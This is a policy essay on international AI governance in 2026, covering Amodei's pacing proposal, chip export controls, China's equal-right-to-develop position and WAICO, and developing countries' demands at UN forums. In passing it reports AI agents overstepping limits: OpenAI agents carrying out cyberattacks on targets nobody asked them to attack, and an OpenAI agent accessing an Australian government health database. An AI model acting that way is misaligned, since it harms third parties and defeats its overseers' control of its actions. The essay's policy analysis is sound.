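Amodei used to think that a slowdown was impossible. In January 2026, he argued that autocracies would simply continue if democracies slowed down (Puel, 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*). He changed his position on 12 September in an essay on his website, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up AI development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack.

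His plan has three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In November he described the last step as working with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls".

Amodei and the administration both want the United States to stay ahead, but they disagree about how. The administration resists limits and has allowed Nvidia to sell some powerful chips to China. Amodei wants limits and tighter chip controls.

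Another claim in the September essay, reported by Bauschard, helps explain why he combines the two. If China does not slow down, democracies can slow only by the length of their lead, or Chinese projects would overtake them. Chip controls lengthen the lead and so give American companies more time for safety work.

The time gained from the American lead may not be enough. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years, and that the American lead is far shorter than that. If Lifland is right, the United States cannot gain enough time by itself and needs an agreement with China.

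### Amodei's ladder of agreements

The September essay ranks possible agreements with rival states from the most feasible to the least. Huamani and Chan report four levels.

The easiest agreement would ban "certain narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI", such as producing biological weapons or helping users make them. The United States and China have already renounced biological weapons by treaty, so neither would lose a military option it openly claims. Their companies would have to refuse some requests and pay for safeguards. This could be a greater burden for China, the follower, because Chinese companies publish many of their best models for anyone to download, and users can then strip out the safeguards. A strict ban might force those companies to keep some models private, although free distribution is one of their main ways of competing with American firms.

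The next step is to test models before release for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, possibly through a global standards body. Both sides would give up time and some secrecy. The leader has more secrets to lose, since testers would see its strongest models before anyone else. The follower would reveal how far behind it is, which would weaken its position in later bargaining. It might also have to accept tests designed by the leader's experts, because they have the most experience with frontier models.

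A speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better versions of themselves, would be even harder to agree on, because the leader would give up its fastest way to extend its lead and the follower would give up a possible way to overtake. AI systems that do research could make up for some of what the follower lacks in other areas, though they would still need chips to run on.

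Amodei's proposals for American law illustrate how such a limit might work. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Suppose the American lead is six months. If China did not wait and all American work stopped during each wait, two 90-day waits would use up the lead. The real loss would be smaller, because researchers could keep working without the new model's help. But it would add up from one model to the next, so such a rule would be much easier to accept if China followed it too.

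The hardest agreement would be "full pacing", or even a pause, in which governments substantially limit the overall rate of AI development. Both the leader and the follower would give up revenue from better models. The leader would also give up the chance to make its lead decisive, and the follower would have to stop while it was behind.

A proposal by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, shows how much a pause would require. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research, while people could keep using current AI systems that are safe. Checking compliance is central to the plan because the parties would not trust each other. Anthropic's CEO, Amodei, wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development was infeasible and undesirable. By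 7 December he was willing to support a pause if it was global, verifiable and included China, according to Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*.

### Would a speed limit cost the leader much?

Amodei argues that slowing self-improving AI from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up "relatively little strategic advantage" and could make the world much safer. Whether this is true depends on how fast each side would move without a limit.

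In a simple example, AI progress consists of equal steps. Both states advance 12 steps a year, and the leader is 6 steps ahead, so the follower is six months behind. If both accept a limit of 6 steps a year, the leader is still 6 steps ahead, but the follower now needs a full year to reach the leader's current position. The lead has doubled in time. In this case Amodei is right, and the leader gives up nothing relative to its rival.

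Suppose self-improving AI lets the leader advance 24 steps a year while the follower still advances 12. Without a limit, the leader would be 18 steps ahead after a year. With a limit of 12 steps for both, the lead would stay at 6. By accepting the limit, the leader would give up 12 steps of advantage, while the follower wouldn't have to slow down.

The second case is probably closer to the present, because the American lead in hardware is growing. If American companies also turn that hardware into self-improving AI sooner, a common speed limit would mostly restrict them. That makes the limit attractive to the follower and helps explain the Trump administration's resistance.

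Amodei can still be right if the extra 12 steps are worth little. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country with its deterrent. Once a country can retaliate after any attack, another hundred missiles add little to its security. But a large enough lead in AI could overwhelm every defence, as Amodei's own image of Marines fighting swordsmen suggests. A state that believed this would want the extra steps, though it might still accept the limit if it feared losing control of its own systems more than it valued a decisive lead over China.

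Missile caps were also easier to check. *The 700 Club* (Lewis, 2026) proposes that the United States, Russia and China each promise to have no more than 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers, the limit in the expired New START treaty. The plan needs no inspections because satellites can count these weapons. Satellites can't show whether an AI model is helping to design its successor, so checking a speed limit would require China to admit evaluators to its AI companies, as Anthropic has done. China would expect the same access to American companies. If cheating went undetected, even a modest limit could put the honest side at a serious disadvantage.

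The missile comparison also raises a problem for anyone who wants to preserve a lead. Lewis's cap is the same for all three countries, and each is already below it, so none would have to cut anything. Lewis acknowledges that the cap would not stop China from moving towards parity. A similar speed limit would treat the two sides equally, but Amodei would combine it with chip controls meant to keep one of them behind.

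### How the US government ranked other countries

In the last days of Joe Biden's presidency, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which showed how preserving the lead could affect other countries. Only 18 close partners, including Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, joined the United States in the top tier, which faced few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes formed the bottom tier.

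More than a hundred countries fell in between. Each was allowed about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, although a government could get more by reaching a security agreement with the United States. To avoid applying for a licence each time they built, American cloud companies had to keep at least half of their AI compute in the United States and put no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country.

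The tiers did not match the principle that democracies should hold the lead. Poland, a NATO ally, was in the middle tier, as were Switzerland, Israel and India. The US government judged countries on the risk that chips might reach China through them and on how closely they cooperated with the United States, so being a democracy was not enough for the top tier. Governments in the middle tier had reason to wonder whether a coalition of democracies would treat them any better.

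The Trump administration withdrew the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The Commerce Department said it would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status. Nvidia had also warned that customers it could not serve would turn to Chinese suppliers. Both objections were consistent with the United States keeping its lead, which the administration expected to preserve better by selling American technology widely than by rationing it.

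Controls from 2022 and 2023 stayed in force. They require licences for selling advanced chips to China and some other countries, including the Gulf states, but not to most of the countries that the Diffusion Rule would have capped. The US government has negotiated large sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates individually.

The Commerce Department relaxed the controls on China in January 2026. It agreed to review applications to sell the H200 and chips of similar strength case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. Nvidia's most powerful chips stayed off limits. For each approved model, the total performance a seller ships to China may not exceed half of what it ships to customers in the United States. This is in effect an allocation rule, but China had no part in writing it, and the United States can change it at any time.

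### Would the follower accept permanent second place?

A fixed ratio of compute looks worse to the state with less of it, because the absolute gap widens as both states add compute. Take the world's compute today as 100 units, of which the United States has 72 and China 10. If both grow at the current global rate of 3.3-fold a year, the United States will have about 238 units and China 33 after one year. China's compute will have more than tripled and its share will be unchanged, but the gap will have grown from 62 units to about 205. If AI brings military power, a Chinese government that signed a treaty fixing the ratio would be agreeing to fall further behind in absolute terms every year.

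The United States has objected to much milder terms. In 1972 it signed an interim agreement that allowed the Soviet Union more long-range missiles, although American forces had more bombers and warheads. Congress approved the agreement but urged the president not to accept lower levels than the Soviet Union's in any future treaty. Japan also came to resent the lower naval ratio it had accepted in 1922. A leading state that would refuse second place can hardly call its rival unreasonable for refusing it too.

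Trying to make the lead overwhelming also carries a risk. Bauschard cites a warning by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, that Beijing might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development if it believed American companies were close to human-level AI. As the American lead grew, China could conclude that it had little time left to act. Amodei's plan for the leader to use its lead to slow down assumes that the follower will wait in the meantime.

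The best reply is to compare a frozen ratio with what would happen without a treaty. China's share is already under pressure from the rising American share, and Huawei produces only a small fraction as much AI compute as Nvidia. If that continues, a treaty that fixed China's share at 10% would keep it from falling below that. The treaty would also reduce the danger of an accident in either country. In the 16-unit example, dividing the total in proportion to no-deal strength gives the follower only a quarter, but that is still twice what it gets by racing.

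This reply works only if the Chinese government expects to keep losing ground. If it believes that its chip industry will catch up in ten years, a permanent ratio would require it to give up the gains it expects. An agreement that expired after three or four years would require it to give up much less, because China could renegotiate the shares once its position had improved. The United States might hesitate to sign such an agreement for the same reason.

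Amodei's coalition offers countries that are behind another way to catch up, since those that meet its standards can join and get access to its chips. That could be a real opportunity for Brazil or India. To join, the Chinese Communist Party would have to give up methods of surveillance and censorship that it considers essential to its rule, so it is unlikely to see the coalition as open to China.

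The United States could more realistically offer China access to chips, allowing more sales in return for a speed limit that inspectors can check. The Trump administration has been willing to sell chips but does not want the limit. Amodei wants the limit but insists on keeping export controls, which rules out the offer most likely to persuade China to accept it.

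## China's case for an equal right to develop

Chinese officials hold that every state has an equal right to develop AI and that safety must not become a pretext for holding others back. The government rejects letting one country, or a group of like-minded countries, decide how far everyone else can go with the technology. Its officials think rules should come from bodies that any country can join.

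### What the official texts claim

The clearest statement of this position is the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping announced in October 2023. China (2025) filed it again two years later with a panel of the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development, which suggests it is still policy. Under the Initiative, governments should give development and security equal weight, and all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. The Initiative also opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' progress, and monopolies or coercive measures that disrupt the supply chain. This description fits American chip controls, although the Initiative doesn't name the United States.

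The Global AI Governance Action Plan followed in July 2025. Its opening, published in Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes AI as a possible "international public good" that also brings unprecedented risks. The phrase suits trained models better than chips, because any number of countries can use the same model at once. The plan encourages countries to build data centres, share open-source software, help poorer states and assess risks together. It does not cap anyone's compute or call on anyone to slow down.

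An equal right to develop could mean several things, and they would lead to very different treaties. At its weakest, it means only that no government may block another's progress. That would rule out chip controls but leave the richest countries free to buy the most chips. It might also mean that every state has the same ceiling, which would let China build up to the American level, or that every person has an equal allowance. An allowance per person would raise China's share of the world's compute from about 10% to about 17%, though India would get slightly more than China. The official texts clearly support the weakest meaning and contain no formula for the others.

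Chinese experts have gone into more detail. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) comes from a group led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, with contributors from Alibaba, Tencent and other companies. It doesn't commit the Chinese government, but many of its contributors work for Chinese state bodies. The paper lists restrictions on the trade in high-end chips among the causes of a widening gap between countries. It also cites UN figures showing that only seven of the UN's 193 member states took part in all of seven major AI governance initiatives, while 118 took part in none.

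The group wants a system that takes account of each country's stage of development, with technology sharing under security controls and special funds at the development banks. This resembles the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities in climate law, under which all states share a duty but those with more responsibility or capacity do more.

The group also argues that export controls have not effectively stopped AI from spreading and may even weaken the countries that use them. If so, the controls have harmed China less than the complaint about chips implies. Amodei's view that the controls are a major cause of the American lead better supports the Chinese grievance.

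### The organisation in Shanghai

China has also built an institution around these ideas. On 16 July 2026, Foreign Minister Wang Yi and representatives of 28 other countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will be based in Shanghai, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more countries, including Iran, Vietnam and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to the ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

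SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, lists all 37 signatories in *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Sixteen are in Asia, thirteen in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. They include Brazil, Indonesia, Russia and South Africa, but not the United States, India, Japan or any member of the European Union. A Chinese research centre estimates that the 37 cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. Their share of compute is much smaller, because most of the world's compute is in the United States and much of the rest is in Europe, Japan and other places that have not signed.

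SESEC calls all 37 countries members, but the agreement takes effect only after three of them ratify it. According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean who reviewed the agreement's articles, WAICO deals only with civilian AI. Its functions include training people, encouraging open-source projects, matching countries that need AI services with countries that can supply them, and bringing national rules and technical standards closer together. None of the functions he lists involves inspecting data centres or limiting compute.

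A Council of all members will decide by consensus if possible, and otherwise by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. Under these rules, China has no formal veto in its own organisation. Any state may apply to join, and the agreement sets no criteria for membership, but the Council must approve each application. Amodei's proposed coalition of democracies would also offer its members access to technology, but it would first require them to reject AI-powered repression.

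WAICO does have a rule for dividing its own costs. Members will pay according to the Universal Postal Union's contribution classes, and the Council may take their level of development and ability to pay into account. Companies, individuals and other organisations may also contribute if the Council agrees. The rule shows that China accepts different burdens for countries at different levels of development, at least when the sums are small, though a secretariat's budget is far easier to divide than compute.

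It is debatable whether the World AI Cooperation Organization is the inclusive body that Chinese officials call for. They presented it in 2025 as a "useful supplement" to the UN, which they call the main channel for AI governance, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*. State broadcaster CGTN (2026) describes it as an answer to the Global South's call to close the digital divide. Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business news service, notes that it stands outside the UN system and reflects Beijing's ambition to lead on AI standards. These descriptions are compatible, because most of the signatories have little AI industry of their own, and a platform that matches supply with demand will probably match them with Chinese suppliers. SESEC doubts whether an open structure will prevent Chinese-led standards from becoming the norm in practice. A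 country may adopt those standards without a vote if, for example, it builds its hospitals' software on a Chinese model.

### The reply to Amodei

The Chinese government replied mildly in public to Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026, which combined pacing with chip controls. When asked about the essay two days later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that all parties should work together on AI, and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) includes these remarks but does not report that Guo rejected a slowdown. It also reports that the head of China's Ministry of State Security had recently called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks.

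State media were much harsher. The *Global Times*, which the Communist Party controls, had already published an editorial calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) summarises a later *Global Times* report that quoted three Chinese researchers. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, objected that Amodei accepts that pacing needs China's cooperation but openly wants to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan of the Shenzhen Institute argued that once people think AI will decide national security, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" rather than an ordinary business.

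Stan also quotes the Chinese commerce ministry as calling the essay further proof that the United States seeks "technological hegemony in AI". ABC News connects the ministry only with a separate dispute about copying American models, so the remark may not have been about the essay. The difference in tone matters for negotiations because an editorial can win support at home without binding anyone, and a foreign ministry that has not refused to discuss pacing can still discuss it.

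### A limit combined with a handicap

Xiang's objection is the core of the Chinese case against Amodei's plan. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute made the same point to ABC News, asking what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States wants it from China while restricting China's access to compute.

A variation on the earlier example, in which AI progress consists of equal steps, shows what China might lose under a treaty. The leader again starts 6 steps ahead and, without a treaty, advances 16 steps a year. Chip controls hold the follower to 8 steps a year, but a breakthrough, such as a much more efficient way to train models, would let it advance 20. A treaty would limit both states to 12 steps a year. If the leader also lifted its chip controls, the follower could buy enough chips to reach that limit.

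| Follower's position after two years | No breakthrough | Breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| No treaty, chip controls | 22 steps behind | 2 steps ahead |
| Speed limit with chip controls | 14 steps behind | 6 steps behind |
| Speed limit without chip controls | 6 steps behind | 6 steps behind |

If a treaty limits the speed of AI development while chip controls stay in place, the trailing country can fall further behind but never catch up. If its own efforts fail, the controls keep it slow, and if they succeed, the treaty stops it from overtaking. Without a treaty, it at least has a chance of taking the lead, so a Chinese official could understandably call the package unfair.

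The same table also gives the follower a reason to sign. If no breakthrough comes, the follower is 14 steps behind with the package and 22 steps behind without it, because the speed limit mostly restrains the leader. A follower that cared only about the average size of the gap would prefer the package whenever it thought a breakthrough less likely than not. The Chinese objection is therefore strongest for a government that is confident of catching up, or that would rather risk falling further behind than accept second place by treaty.

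Chip controls also reduce China's share under Nash's formula, because they worsen the outcome China would face without a deal. This is ordinary leverage from an American point of view, but from a Chinese one, the United States has weakened China and then offered it terms that reflect that weakness.

### The dispute over distillation

Americans have their own complaint about unfair advantage, which concerns distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. A developer might send Claude a million difficult questions, record the answers and train its own model to give similar ones. The developer's model gains some of Claude's abilities, though the developer hasn't paid for all the research behind them or seen how Claude works inside.

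A few days before Amodei's essay, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency alleged in a joint advisory that Chinese developers had made "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models, including Claude and OpenAI's GPT. According to ABC News, China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation. It accused the United States of seeking to monopolize the AI industry.

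The ministry's reply contains both a denial and a justification. American companies keep records of who sends their models questions and how many, which could help test the denial. The justification depends on what the owner of a model is entitled to, and records cannot settle that.

The American side can point out that its companies paid for the original research and sell access on conditions. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competitors. The Chinese side's reply that distillation is common does not fully answer this complaint, which is about distilling a rival's model against its owner's terms. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and nobody objects to that.

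A better defence of distillation would start with how the models were made. In *AI for the common good* (2026), a column for the Chinese state magazine *Beijing Review*, Edemilson Paraná, a sociologist at University College Dublin, argues that advanced models draw on generations of science, publicly funded research, creative work and everyday social interaction, while a few corporations own and control the results. Paraná doesn't discuss distillation, but if everybody helped to produce the models, American companies have a weaker claim to forbid others to learn from them. The argument applies equally to the Chinese models that companies keep private, and it would support sharing with Malawi at least as strongly as copying by Alibaba.

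The case for pacing depends partly on how much Chinese companies rely on distillation. If they progress mainly by copying American models, an American slowdown would slow them too, and the United States would have less reason to fear that China would overtake it. If they can keep progressing without American models, that fear is more reasonable, but stopping distillation would do less to preserve the American lead.

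### A principle that suits the follower

One would expect a country in second place to demand an equal right to develop. China's interest in the principle doesn't make it wrong, just as the US Congress's interest in the equal levels it demanded after the 1972 missile agreement didn't make equality a bad rule. But that interest does raise the question of whether China observes the principle in areas where it is ahead.

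China's record is poor on rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets and many electronic parts. It refines most of the world's supply. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export several of them, and in October it announced much wider controls, which it suspended the following month as part of a truce with the United States. Chinese officials justified the controls on national security grounds, as the United States does its chip restrictions. They could answer that they were responding to pressure, and the timing supports this. Even so, a government that uses its control over a supply as leverage is defending a weaker principle than an equal right for all. It may accept such controls in a conflict and object mainly to being their target.

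### Restrictions at home

The Chinese government also limits what people inside China can do with AI. Under rules from 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public must keep its output in line with "core socialist values", and many have to pass a security assessment first. Since September 2025 they have also had to label AI-generated content. The World Internet Conference cites both sets of rules as examples of responsible governance.

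In the Chinese government's terms, the right to develop AI belongs to states, and respect for sovereignty lets each state regulate its own territory. Demanding openness abroad while practising censorship at home is consistent on those terms, though critics see a contradiction. But this makes the claim much narrower, because an equal right to develop gives nothing to a Chinese citizen who wants an uncensored model.

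In negotiations, China could present its domestic AI rules as a safety burden it already carries. The rules do show that it can make its companies submit to checks before releasing a product. But much of the burden comes from rules that protect the Communist Party from criticism and do nothing to reduce the danger of a biological attack or a loss of control over AI, so other countries would have little reason to give China credit for that part.

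Some of China's chip shortage is also its own choice. The *Financial Times* reported in September 2025 that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia makes for the Chinese market. Refusing some foreign chips to build up a domestic industry is different from being unable to buy the best ones, but it makes it harder for treaty negotiators to decide how much of the gap to attribute to American controls.

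### Equal rights and equal inspection

A speed limit would achieve little without inspections, which are the hardest issue for the Chinese position. China's experts have gone further on inspection than its government. The World Internet Conference group praises the International Atomic Energy Agency for combining rigorous inspections with technical assistance. It also proposes joint testing of frontier models, international rules for computing power, and emergency procedures that could suspend hazardous research across borders. But the government's new organisation has no power to inspect and excludes military AI.

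The nuclear comparison is odd for a state that demands equality. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons must accept inspections of their nuclear material, while China and the other four recognised nuclear powers admit inspectors only on terms they have offered voluntarily. A similar system for AI would probably give the leading states privileges that the Initiative rules out for every state. Equal inspection would mean that the same inspectors, with the same powers, could enter data centres in both China and the United States.

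China has reasons to resist inspections. Inspectors who counted chips would find the smuggled ones, and those who examined training data might find the outputs of American models. An amnesty for past smuggling and distillation would remove part of the problem, but the US government would then have to forgive conduct that its agencies call malicious.

The United States, which has more secrets to lose, also has reasons to resist inspection. As long as it offers China a limit on the pace of AI development that comes with chip controls, the Chinese government can decline without revealing whether it objects to inspection or only to the terms. That would be much harder if the United States offered the same inspections for both sides, with more chips for China as long as China complied.

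## Developing countries' case for access, a say and lighter duties

The United States and China could bargain over chips and inspections without consulting other countries, but the results would affect them all. Developing countries, often called the Global South, want three things from a wider agreement: access to compute and the best models, an equal voice in making the rules, and lighter or later duties for states that did not create the danger. Each claim rests on its own argument, and an agreement could include one without the others. China supports much of what developing countries want and has recruited many of them into its new AI organisation.

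### Access to compute and models

The simplest argument for access is that developing countries have little computing power of their own. Brazil, one of the largest economies in the developing world, had 1% of the world's data centres and 0.2% of its computing power in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI*.

It is unclear how much a country loses by having so little compute. The World Bank has said AI could bring developing countries a century's worth of development within a decade if they close gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. The International Monetary Fund estimates that, under the right conditions, AI could add about 4% to Sub-Saharan Africa's economy over the next ten years, or less than half a percent a year. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026) reports both figures. They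 are too far apart to help a negotiator decide how much compute a country should have.

At the AI summit that India hosted in February 2026, Kenyan technology entrepreneur Shikoh Gitau estimated that Africa needs 2.5 million hours a year on GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work) and has access to about 5% of that, according to Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026). About 285 GPUs running day and night would supply the full 2.5 million hours. If an hour cost $3, the total would be $7.5 million a year. India plans a public stock of more than 38,000 GPUs, which could do the same amount of work in under three days.

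Her estimate presumably covers what African researchers and start-ups could use soon, because running a chatbot for a billion people would take far more chips. Even so, the leading companies could easily afford to provide this initial access. At the summit, Vilas Dhar, who runs an American charitable foundation, questioned whether developing countries should put compute ahead of basic needs such as energy for their people.

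Other groups argue that rich countries owe developing countries access. The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, two civil society coalitions, say the South already supplies much of AI's labour, minerals, land, energy and water, while a handful of American and Chinese companies control over 90% of the world's AI data-centre capacity. Their statement, published by the Association for Progressive Communications as *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), calls for "global public compute".

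The argument that developing countries are owed something for their contributions to AI has some merit. In 2023 *Time* magazine reported that a contractor for OpenAI had paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and abuse. A follower of Nozick would answer that the workers accepted the wage and that the mines sold their ore. That answer is weaker for the text and pictures in training data, which companies often copied without asking. But even if the argument succeeds, it helps countries such as Kenya, which supplied workers, and the Democratic Republic of Congo, which supplied ore, much more than countries such as Barbados, which supplied very little of either.

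### A voice in making the rules

Many governments say access isn't enough. Saurabh Garg, the Indian official who led the February summit's working group on sharing AI resources, said most countries he consulted also wanted "agency in AI". In the Security Council that September, the Congolese foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, objected to developing countries receiving standards they had played no adequate part in writing. *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards*, the Government of India's summary of another session at the summit, reports that these countries want to avoid becoming "rule-takers".

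Developing countries mainly argue that AI can harm them although they have no control over it. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A poorer government might never have found out. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer security incidents and low-income countries have six.

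Models can also be less safe in African languages and Caribbean creoles than in English, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). A model that a company has tested thoroughly in California could therefore still be dangerous when sold in Barbados.

This is a good argument for giving these countries a hearing, but it is less clear that it justifies an equal voice, which could mean a seat, a vote or a veto. Developing countries that all demand equality can still disagree about whether it should be between states or between people. One vote per state would give Barbados, with fewer than 300,000 people, as much weight as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Allocating votes by population would be better for India but would leave Barbados with about one vote in 30,000. Dividing compute by population would give Barbados the same tiny share.

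### Lighter or later duties

The two civil society coalitions also want AI agreements to follow the climate principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, under which the countries whose companies created the danger should bear most of the safety burden. A practical argument for this is that a testing regime Google's lawyers can handle might put a start-up in Nairobi out of business. *Summary Multilateral AI Diplomacy Feb 5* (2026) lists as a risk that overly complex compliance rules will exclude small firms, and adds that rules must be usable in countries with very different capacities.

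Much of this exemption would come automatically. The European Union's AI Act, for example, by default applies its strictest rules for models to those whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Very few companies outside the United States, China and Europe train models that large. An agreement with a similar threshold would spare nearly every developing country the most expensive duties, even if it didn't mention development.

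The claim matters more for a country like India, whose companies may cross such a threshold in a few years. Those companies could argue that they deserve the same chance to grow without limits that American companies had for years. But a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon does not depend on its developer's nationality. A grace period for an Indian frontier model would expose Indians to the danger along with everyone else, so extra time is easier to defend for paperwork than for safeguards.

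Some duties would fall on countries with no frontier developers, which might have to report incidents, track imported chips to prevent smuggling, and test foreign models in local languages. Exempting these countries would leave gaps that smugglers and attackers could exploit. It makes more sense for richer countries to pay for this work, which would relieve the burden without lowering the standard.

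### Developing countries want different things

India has its own companies and data centres, and it wants room to expand them. A low worldwide cap on compute would hurt India more than most developing countries because India would come closer to reaching it. India has proposed Maitri, a voluntary platform for sharing compute, data and models, from which each country could choose the parts it wanted. It has stayed out of China's organisation, and it attended the 2026 summit of the G7, the group of large rich democracies, as a guest. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* lists Kenya, Brazil, Egypt and South Korea as the other partner countries.

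Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates belong to the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN. They have money and cheap energy, so they need American permission to buy chips, not donations. The United States has already negotiated large sales with each of them. A government that can get what it wants from a bilateral deal has little reason to endanger it by joining a common front with poorer countries such as Malawi.

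Small island states are very unlikely to build frontier models. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants protection for her country as a customer of AI companies. At the Bridgetown summit in November 2026, she agreed that an AI company should have to pay if its agent broke into a Barbadian bank, allAfrica reported. She also agreed that her government needs a "kill switch" to shut off a company's models in an emergency, and she wants it to be a condition of the sale.

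The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* argues that dividing the world into North and South obscures the coalitions that could work. That seems right, since Barbados may have more in common with Norway on liability and emergency shutdowns than with Saudi Arabia on chips.

### What the UN meetings of 2026 granted

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with co-chairs from El Salvador and Estonia. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that delegations from 163 countries attended, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the countries had never before taken part in a discussion on AI. The Dialogue gave those countries a voice, if only by including them in the discussion.

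Developing countries got less than they asked for at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), the South Centre, an intergovernmental research organisation of developing countries, called for financing and measurable progress. The co-chairs agreed that sustained investment and access to technology were essential, and that countries need capacity as well as access. But the four areas of "emerging convergence" in UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* do not include a sum of money, a donor, a deadline or lighter duties for developing countries.

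Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* points out that governments did not negotiate the summary, which reduces its political weight. The Dialogue also cannot produce binding results. A diplomat from Saint Kitts and Nevis, a small island state, will co-chair its next session in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

The Security Council does have such power, and on 23 September it held its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI. France, which chaired the meeting, wanted countries to write common rules within the UN. Russia's representative said each state should decide on its own controls (尚 and 谭, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). China's ambassador called for development and security to be given equal weight. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the United States, said that rapid progress was no reason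 to pause and that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

The executives in the room were more accommodating. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI said laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone, and that he wanted democratic governments to shape them. This did not fully meet Wagner's request, because American voters could shape those decisions without the Congolese. Wagner was heard, but the meeting was a briefing, so she received no commitment. The United States and China could also veto any resolution that gave developing countries control over such decisions.

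Two months later, Barbados and the UN held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Organisers had planned no negotiated outcome. Guterres called on governments to start work on a common framework for managing AI risks, with shared approaches to testing, independent oversight, and support for countries that cannot afford to carry it out. Gill had described the framework beforehand as neither a treaty nor regulation. Guterres wants it ready within a year, but he leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to finish it.

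Participants at Bridgetown proposed that governments, companies and charities give every country a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of GPUs. The summit's Call to Action urged them to invest more in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), but this does not guarantee funding.

### How a regional pool might work

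Several neighbouring countries could share one data centre and book time on it. A university in Barbados might need a hundred chips for one week and none for the next month, when a hospital network in Jamaica could use them. Sharing would reduce the risk that a data centre stands idle because a country lacks the data, models or skilled people to use it. Martin Tisné, founder of the AI charity Current AI, has warned about such "white elephant" data centres.

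Distance makes it somewhat harder for countries to share compute. Shaun Seow, who heads a philanthropic alliance in Asia, said at the Indian summit that delays of 50 to 100 milliseconds make sharing impractical for India and Indonesia. Such delays would matter for a system that has to react instantly, but they would matter little for training a model or producing an answer that takes several seconds anyway. Laws that require a country's data to stay within its borders are probably a bigger obstacle, because faster connections would not remove them.

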